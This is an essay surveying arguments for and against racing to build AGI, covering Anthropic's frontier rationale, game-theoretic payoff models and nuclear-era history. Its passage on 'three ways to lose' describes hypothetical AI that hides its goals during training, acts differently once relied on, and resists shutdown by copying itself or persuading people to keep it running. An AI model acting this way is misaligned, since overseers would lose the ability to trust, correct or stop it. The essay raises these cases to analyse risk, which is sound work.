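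The worst dangers may appear only in systems that are close to human level, so researchers who study weaker ones might never see them. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In debate, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which answer is right, which doesn't help if the arguments are incoherent. Researchers also need to know how their methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence.

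Anthropic believes that working with somebody else's models isn't enough. An outside researcher who can only send questions to a model can't examine its internal workings or change how it is trained. Anthropic therefore wanted an organisation that could build large models and put safety first.

Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safer might hasten the release of dangerous systems. But it argued that cautious researchers would make slow progress on the problems that mattered if they worked only on models far behind the frontier. To limit the harm, Anthropic didn't publish most of its research on making models more capable. It also trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to deploy Claude once publicly available models had nearly caught up.

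This is a good argument for working near the frontier, but it doesn't show that a safety-minded company needs to be ahead. A company slightly behind the leader could do most of the same experiments and would put less pressure on everyone else. But it might struggle to attract customers and investors to pay for its next model, and it would learn about the newest dangers after the leader did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and later released models that advanced the frontier.

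### Why states might want a lead

Aschenbrenner applies the argument to countries. He thinks superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an illustration. The American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would speed up military research so much.

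He has little hope for a treaty during the race. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, enough to retaliate even if the other rushed to build more. If a lead of a few months in AGI is decisive, neither side would have that protection against a rival that cheated.

Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option.

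However, a government that is about to lose could attack instead of accepting a deal. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a note that there would be a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it built drone swarms or a perfect missile defence. China would have most reason to strike at the very moment he would offer the deal. An earlier offer might be safer, but China would still hope to win and might refuse it.

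In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a more gradual version, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits with every country that supported its strategy to promote democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that helped other countries use civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough to start this process, but he called the strategy his "current guess" and said it would require extraordinarily wise decisions.

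The 2024 proposal was mainly about protecting democracy, and quick development was part of the plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave caution a larger role. If export controls held back authoritarian countries for a few years, he argued, democracies could spend some of that time building AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain companies within the democracies, which a national lead alone doesn't do. Without such rules, an American company that slows down because America is ahead of China risks being overtaken by its American competitors.

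The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that, regardless of one's ethical or political preferences, the strategy is flawed and against America's own security interests.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in Perry World House's collection. She thinks the years before AGI are the dangerous ones, because states can't tell what their rivals have built or what they intend to do with it. She compares these years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If developers reached AGI quickly and let other countries see their progress, the dangerous period would be shorter.

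She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. A government considering a blockade could use it to predict the economic damage and the chance that the other side would escalate. Rivals who built separate systems with similar assumptions and methods would be more likely to foresee the same consequences, even if they never shared the systems.

If Kreps is right, a faster race might reduce the risk of war by miscalculation, and the 5 points in the invented example would be too high. But her case depends on governments and competing companies being able to see signs of progress, such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it reveals its capabilities while its rival hides them, and suggests disclosing in small steps that others can verify, for instance by tracking chips and energy use. Her argument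 also gives no reason to think that a faster developer would be better at controlling its AI.

Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, thinks the speed of the competition is itself the danger, because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. The editors suggest that the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes developers less open. If it does, the speed and openness that Kreps's argument needs are compatible only if the leader is willing to show its progress when its rivals do not.

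### Who counts as safety-minded

Almost any developer can claim to be the careful one. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members say superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it. The history of the leading companies makes this look like a real problem. Amodei says OpenAI was founded with claims that it would build AI the right way, but he and his colleagues decided its leaders weren't taking this seriously, so they left and started a competitor.

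If every group that distrusts the existing developers joins the race, the added risk can cancel the benefit of a careful leader. In the invented example, one careful newcomer added 5 points to the risk. Suppose four join, each adding 5 points, and one of them is certain to lead. The risk is then 10% plus 20 points, or 30%, the same as if a careless developer had won without them. A fifth would raise it to 35%, even though each newcomer could be more careful than the company it hoped to beat.

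Amodei answers that people should look at what a company gives up. When his interviewer pointed out that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's mission as marketing, he said the company had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years without commercial return, and had published the results. He also said it delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and so gave up a chance to lead the market. These choices are better evidence than a mission statement because they cost money. But Amodei chose the examples himself, and a small company's decision in 2022 is weak evidence of what a large one will do when it has far more to lose.

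A stronger answer in his later writing is that nobody should have to trust an AI company's good intentions. Amodei says the way AI companies are governed deserves a lot of scrutiny, and that ordinary corporate governance probably isn't good enough. Aschenbrenner also avoids claiming his side is wiser. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and prefers democracies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes. But Amodei points out that AI lets very few people do what once required many, so a democratic government could use it to get around the safeguards that normally restrain armies and intelligence agencies.

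Anthropic describes evidence that would change its course. In its 2023 essay, the company says that making AI safe may be fairly easy, possible with a great deal of work, or essentially impossible. If it is impossible, Anthropic says its job will be to "sound the alarm" and help the world's institutions prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic might instead argue for a halt while safety research catches up.

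The essay names no test result that would show which of these is true. It warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst case may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore says it should act as though the worst case remains possible until there is enough evidence to rule it out. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that much stronger measures would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", and in September he called for the industry to slow down.

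A reason for everyone to slow down does not necessarily justify one company stopping alone. The closest the 2023 essay comes to unilateral restraint is Anthropic's plan to promise to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Apart from that promise, the company could argue for a halt and still keep building, on the grounds that its competitors would not stop.

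In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner names no finding that would make him give up the race, but he says that a two-month lead leaves no room for safety. If the United States could never get much further ahead than that, most of his argument that racing makes AI safer would disappear, leaving him with the argument that a dictator must not win.

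## The argument that no leader can make the race safe

Some researchers doubt that a lead would add much safety, even if it were much longer than two months. They think the danger comes from racing, whoever is in front. Secrecy doesn't remove it, because governments can race in secret. Putting careful people in the lead doesn't remove it either, because rivals still force them to hurry, and a rival that falls too far behind may attack.

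### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence takes three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and its own AI may escape its control.

The country that starts a race may not win it, and it makes its own defeat more likely if it provokes a slower rival into a crash programme. The winner may also be whoever takes the fewest precautions. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could pay for a frontier training run today, but the survey shows that developers disagree about how much caution is necessary.

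A race could lead to war in more than one way. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would readily attack a nuclear power over a technology that still sounds like science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratory might alarm a government just as much. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And if hackers had secretly broken into one side's military systems, both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

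The risk of losing control comes from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for doing what they want, but the reward only approximates their real aim, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't reveal a system's goals, since many goals would produce the same behaviour. The system might act differently once people relied on it. A superintelligence that sought resources for the reasons Omohundro gave could harm people without intending to. People might not be able to unplug it, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade them to leave it running.

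Rendall and colleagues don't claim that this is certain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but this doesn't mean they expected it to succeed in taking power.

A race would take time and money from safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on safety together. A careful leader could protect its own safety budget, but it couldn't make its rivals do the same. Apparent success might also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues fear that governments and companies would become complacent after aligning an early AGI (getting it to pursue the goals they intended), much as governments have come to assume that nuclear deterrence will always work.

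### How the reasons for racing count against it

Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what else follows from them.

Such an advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. So a nuclear-armed rival that sees one coming has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing country to avoid a serious risk of war:

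- Its rivals may not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the main reason to race disappears.
- It may hide the project, which is unlikely to work when the project needs so much energy, equipment and staff.
- Its rivals may expect to win. But they will expect that only if the race is close, and in a close race nobody has months to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the long lead that is supposed to provide time for safety work is also what would most alarm a rival. Still, the argument assumes that governments are either fully aware of the danger or unaware of it. A government may be worried enough to fund its own project without being sure enough to strike a nuclear power. The doubts that Rendall and colleagues have about preventive war also suggest that an attack is less likely than the argument assumes.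 A leader might therefore build a useful lead before anyone dared to attack it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is greater if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, though they take no position on how large that risk is. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And if its abilities grew suddenly, researchers would have little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

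Even if the AI obeyed orders, those orders would come from a small group. A company, a project leader or part of the security services would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think a project run quickly and in secret is unlikely to preserve the democracy it was meant to defend.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, uses a similar method. It identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or likely to race. It first grants all four and argues that racing would still be too dangerous.

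One reason is that making AI do what its owners want would prevent only some of the possible catastrophes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines because those who use them outcompete those who don't. Only the first is mainly a technical problem. The others call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which governments can't produce faster just because AI research speeds up.

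They also use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to argue that safety research is worth less during a race. The model compares how capable a developer's AI is with the highest level of capability the developer can handle safely. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when the AI is about to pass that limit. A warning is useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may feel unable to.

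Racing would also give safety researchers less time to learn from each model. If it doubles the pace of AI development, the next generation replaces each model in half the time. This weakens Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need to work with frontier models, even though they may well need to.

Later in the paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose AI develops through thirty levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and rivals could stay close by stealing or imitating the leader's models. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the leading AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

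### When racing is the best choice

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, made a shorter version of the argument in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, each side spends money on weapons without getting ahead, but neither can safely stop. One side could still win in theory. Grace argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own interests.

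She compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully. But one of them, who knows that sprinting might break the ice, reasons that Bob might sprint and that he can do it more carefully than Bob. This is close to the argument for a safety-minded leader, but a careful sprinter may break the ice too.

Whether she is right depends on the payoffs. The table below gives one country's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric. *Against racing to AGI* uses these numbers to represent the view it opposes. Higher numbers are better, and being dominated by the rival has a payoff of 0.

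| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had held back.

Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins both, and that the disaster scores −6. A country that races alone has an 80% chance of scoring 4 and a 20% chance of scoring −6, so on average it scores 3.2 − 1.2 = 2. The same calculation changes every score except the one for mutual restraint:

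| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −1.2 |
| Country races | 2 | 0.4 |

A country now does better to hold back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but it still does better to race if its rival races (0.4 rather than −1.2), because it faces the disaster either way and might as well try to win. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, in which two countries that trust each other can stay out of the race.

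With these scores, the change happens when the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster were no worse than being dominated, the change would happen only above 25%. So two people who agree about the odds can still disagree about racing if only one of them thinks rule by a foreign dictator would be about as bad as extinction.

*Against racing to AGI* also concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, but for different reasons. It lowers the score for both countries racing because of the risks, lowers the score for racing alone because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and raises the score for mutual restraint because cooperation has its own benefits. Lowering the score for both racing wouldn't be enough by itself, since each country would still do better by racing, whatever the other did.

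With the scores in the second table, a country should hold back if it is more than about 62% sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman use more extreme scores, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those, a country should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

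### What if the rival races anyway?

All this assumes that both countries see the danger in the same way, but one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose the rival thinks the chance of disaster is 5% instead of 20%. By its own estimate, it scores 3.5 by racing alone, which is better than 3, and it also does better by racing if the other country races, so it races whatever the other country does. The cautious country then does better by racing too, although it believes that both are making a terrible mistake.

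A government may also believe the warnings and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. The leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first would then build the superintelligence, knowing that it might kill everyone. If the leaders thought the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, by the same reasoning they would wait, so the decision to race depends heavily on what each side expects of the other.

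Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The people who decide may also have private reasons to take that risk. Grace pointed out in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

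A rival may even benefit from the other side's caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Dung also co-wrote, models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In some cases between these, each will pause if it trusts the other to.

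In another of the model's outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning even if it is careful. The other state is less afraid and sees a small chance to overtake, so it races. This outcome is especially bad for a safety-minded leader, because its own restraint gives a less careful rival that chance.

Critics of a pause expect China to behave like this. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. It argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

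*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. It argues that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. The country can also use threats or agreements to discourage its rival.

That is a reasonable answer for two governments that haven't yet committed. It is less useful to an AI company, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already competing and none of them can expect the others to hold back. Their choices are those in the right-hand column of the second table, where racing scores higher.

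Holding back could still be better in that column if the company's entry made disaster much more likely. With the scores above, entry would have to raise the chance from 20% to more than 40%. If disaster scored −100 instead of −6, a rise from 20% to 22% would be enough. People who think the worst outcome is human extinction therefore have reason to object to a new competitor that adds only slightly to the danger, while people who expect something less terrible can welcome the same company if it is careful.

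### How talk of a race can create one

When each side will race only if it expects the other to, politicians and executives can change the outcome by how they talk about their rivals. A country facing the scores in the second table would hold back if it were 70% sure that its rival would too. If a few speeches about winning the race reduced its confidence to 50%, it would race, even if the rival's plans had not changed.

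Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of an AI race and of describing AI development as one. Both could lead developers to neglect safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to talk about AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that the story of an "AI arms race" created significant new risks and that falling behind was not the real danger.

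*Against racing to AGI* explains how the story could come true. A country that announces it must win may convince its rival that only racing will keep it safe. The rival may also wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible. Politicians and companies still have reasons to talk this way. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that describing AI as a contest between "us" and "them" wins domestic government support while giving China a reason to join.

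This differs from the older worry about publicity, because a laboratory could publish its results without calling any foreign country an enemy. Keeping projects secret also would not stop a senator from demanding victory over China, since the senator could do so without knowing any laboratory's results.

People may talk about a race because there is one. A government that avoids the word won't slow down a rival that is already racing, and it may prepare too late. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that it seems odd to deny that there is a race when developers say they are racing and are plainly going fast. But she claims that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". The fact that developers are racing doesn't show that the race is worth winning.

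### What would the winner do?

In his 2024 essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. He imagines that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China and shows it off. Other countries then know it can be done and have some idea how, so they start crash programmes of their own.

The United States is then the only country with AGI for about a year. It could try to wreck China's AI programme by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes. It could share the technology to placate China. Or it could enjoy a year of rapid economic growth and wait for China to catch up. Gwern suspects that governments would choose an easier stopgap over any plan that might work. He also dismisses asking the AGIs for a plan, because they may only suggest things the government has already refused to do.

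He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once they knew Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. They had set out to beat Hitler to the bomb, and by finishing it they made sure the Soviet Union would want one.

Some advocates do have an answer. Aschenbrenner proposes a deal with China, and Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. A year might also be enough to disarm the rival if AI sped up military research a hundredfold.

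Gwern's other question, which is harder to answer, is who the "you" in these plans is and why "you" would still be in control when the time came to carry them out. A company's founders may promise to use their lead to work on safety, but a government could take the decision away from them. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

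A safety-minded leader needs a plan for victory more than anyone, because it intends to use up its lead. If it spends the year on careful testing and makes no agreement with its rivals, they will have AGI by the end of it, and they may not have tested theirs at all.

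## Whether attention has started arms races

Gwern complained that by finishing the bomb, the leaders of the Manhattan Project made sure the Soviet Union would want one. Historians know a good deal about what Soviet leaders learned and when, so the bomb is the best case for testing whether attention starts arms races. If it does, alarming news should have led governments to fund laboratories or give military orders when they otherwise would not have. Speeches are weaker evidence, because politicians often warn about arms races without funding them.

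### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, and the energy released would double at every step. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind.

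In December 1938, scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, and the news reached New York in January. A chain reaction depended on whether each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down a remote possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst.

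On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard suggested that steps to prevent publication might be needed and said that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did but didn't mention secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. In March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

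The number of neutrons was still unpublished, so Szilard kept trying. The Columbia physicists asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers, and a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

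The French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They might also lose the credit, and the money they needed to develop nuclear power, if others published first. A mistaken American news release had led them to believe that a team in Washington had already announced the same discovery. They thought scientists everywhere were working on the problem, but according to Weart only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

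On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time, though it is less clear that the French paper prompted them. Weart concludes that the French results set off officially supported research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

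This is strong evidence that publishing a result can start government programmes. Keeping the result secret would probably have delayed them, since few groups were doing the experiment. It is unlikely to have prevented them, because the discovery of fission was already public, German scientists had helped make it, and Europe was about to go to war.

### When secrecy worked

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons and keep a chain reaction going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to.

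Later that year, German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also misled the British, who came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing its relevance to fission. Others protested, some from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. Within weeks, and without government involvement, his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. Scientists who had rejected secrecy a year earlier accepted it because German troops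 were overrunning France.

So Szilard's plan was workable, but his colleagues adopted it only when the danger was obvious to everyone. It protected technical details, not the idea of an atomic bomb, which newspapers had already written about. German engineers who knew the idea still needed the right figure for carbon. An AI laboratory may likewise be able to hide a training method, even though governments already know about AGI.

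### What alerted Stalin

A halt in publication can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the armed forces, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging him to resume nuclear research.

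The story is a popular warning against secrecy, but it may exaggerate what Flerov achieved. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Flerov also wasn't the first to ask for a programme. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, called for a laboratory to develop military uses of uranium, citing recent research that had mostly been published abroad. Leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticised the idea, and Maslov did not get his programme. Flerov was alarmed instead because foreign scientists had stopped publishing, but his letter doesn't seem to have been enough to start a programme either.

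Spies had more effect. Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* describes how, shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, these officials received secret reports that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to build one. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. It stayed small for some time, and in September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory".

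Stalin made the atomic bomb an urgent national project after the United States used two against Japan. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima was destroyed, he put Beria in charge of a special committee with sweeping powers over the work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, helped by spies who had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb.

This sequence supports Gwern's view. Stalin knew about the American project for years but spent little until he had seen the weapon work, and then he spent heavily. Secrecy kept ordinary Soviet physicists guessing, but it achieved little against a government with good spies, and Stalin still learned that the project existed.

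### A project that outlived its purpose

Szilard also helped start the American project. In the summer of 1939 he needed about $35,000 for graphite and uranium, and neither the Army nor the Navy would pay. He and Albert Einstein drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and an adviser delivered the letter on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Roosevelt responded by creating a committee on uranium, and limited government support soon followed.

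The committee did very little at first, and the famous warning led only to a small research budget. When Szilard wanted the committee to impose secrecy in April 1940, the only suggestion he got was that the scientists might censor themselves. Washington committed to building a bomb only after British calculations reached it in 1941 and convinced it that one could be made small enough to drop from an aircraft.

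Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that the German project was far from producing one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, decided that he no longer had a reason to be there and left, but almost nobody else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

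The people who stayed had found other reasons to continue. Some wanted to end the war with Japan, and others were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Even Szilard changed his argument. In January 1944 he urged the government to speed up the work, because he thought the public would not accept what peace would require until it had seen what atomic weapons could do.

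By 1945 Szilard wanted to prevent an atomic attack on Japan. He signed the Franck Report, which warned that an arms race was certain to follow unless the Americans showed what the bomb could do somewhere unpopulated before using it on Japan. In July he circulated a petition to President Harry Truman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves and the military made every effort to keep the petition from reaching Truman's desk. Groves had kept Szilard under surveillance for years and had once drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern him as an "enemy alien".

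This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants safety-minded researchers to start a race. The scientists were right to be afraid and could not have known in 1939 how little Germany would achieve. But although they gave the government a reason to begin, most of them had no say in when it would stop.

After August 1945 every government knew that atomic bombs worked. The next four countries to test one took between four and nineteen years:

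| Country | First test | What moved its government |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | Fear of a German bomb |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | Spies' reports, then Hiroshima |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | The end of American nuclear cooperation in 1946, and the wish for a deterrent of its own |
| France | 13 February 1960 | Doubts about American protection, especially after the Suez crisis of 1956 |
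| China | 16 October 1964 | American nuclear threats in the 1950s |

Attention alone can't explain this pattern, since many other countries had the same information and never built a bomb. The five that did had an enemy they feared or an ally they no longer trusted, as well as the money and engineers to build one. The United States and China have both the motive and the means in AI, so a demonstration of AGI would probably have more effect on them than on most governments.

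### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans could see that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to their cities. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a new Pentagon research agency, ARPA, and Congress had voted money for science education. Sputnik also made existing programmes larger and more urgent. President Dwight Eisenhower had already made the intercontinental missile a top national priority in 1955, and the United States had announced plans for its own satellite that year.

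The alarm also encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a promise to close the "missile gap", though the United States had been ahead all along. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

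Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more money for missiles, and the United States eventually deployed a thousand new Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union built up its own forces in the meantime, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

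The missile gap is the best historical support for the view that governments can race against a rival that isn't keeping up. Secrecy and boasting both made the US overestimate of Soviet missiles worse, and spy satellites eventually corrected it. A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct, because satellites can't count AI systems.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Two months later the Chinese government published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

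The timing fits the attention argument, and the matches probably impressed Chinese officials, but Chinese policy was already moving toward AI. China's 2015 Internet+ initiative listed AI among its priorities, and in October 2016 the Obama administration published an AI research strategy that gave Beijing another reason to write its own. The 2017 plan was mostly about industry, although it also called for civilian and military researchers to work together more closely.

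Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when technology and defence circles took notice of the Chinese plan. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This growth looks like a military response to the plan, but it came years later, and the Pentagon had set up Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, in April 2017, before the plan came out. Better technology would have attracted some of the money even without a rival.

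Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world was more widely publicized but backed by less action. He was speaking to students in September 2017, and added that it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly. Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019, and none of the leading developers is Russian. Judging by public statements alone would have overstated Russia's position in the race.

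### From chip controls to the AI Action Plan

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This was the most forceful act by any government in the AI contest. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that American officials said the controls were meant to cut off chips that powered China's military modernisation, surveillance systems and broader economy.

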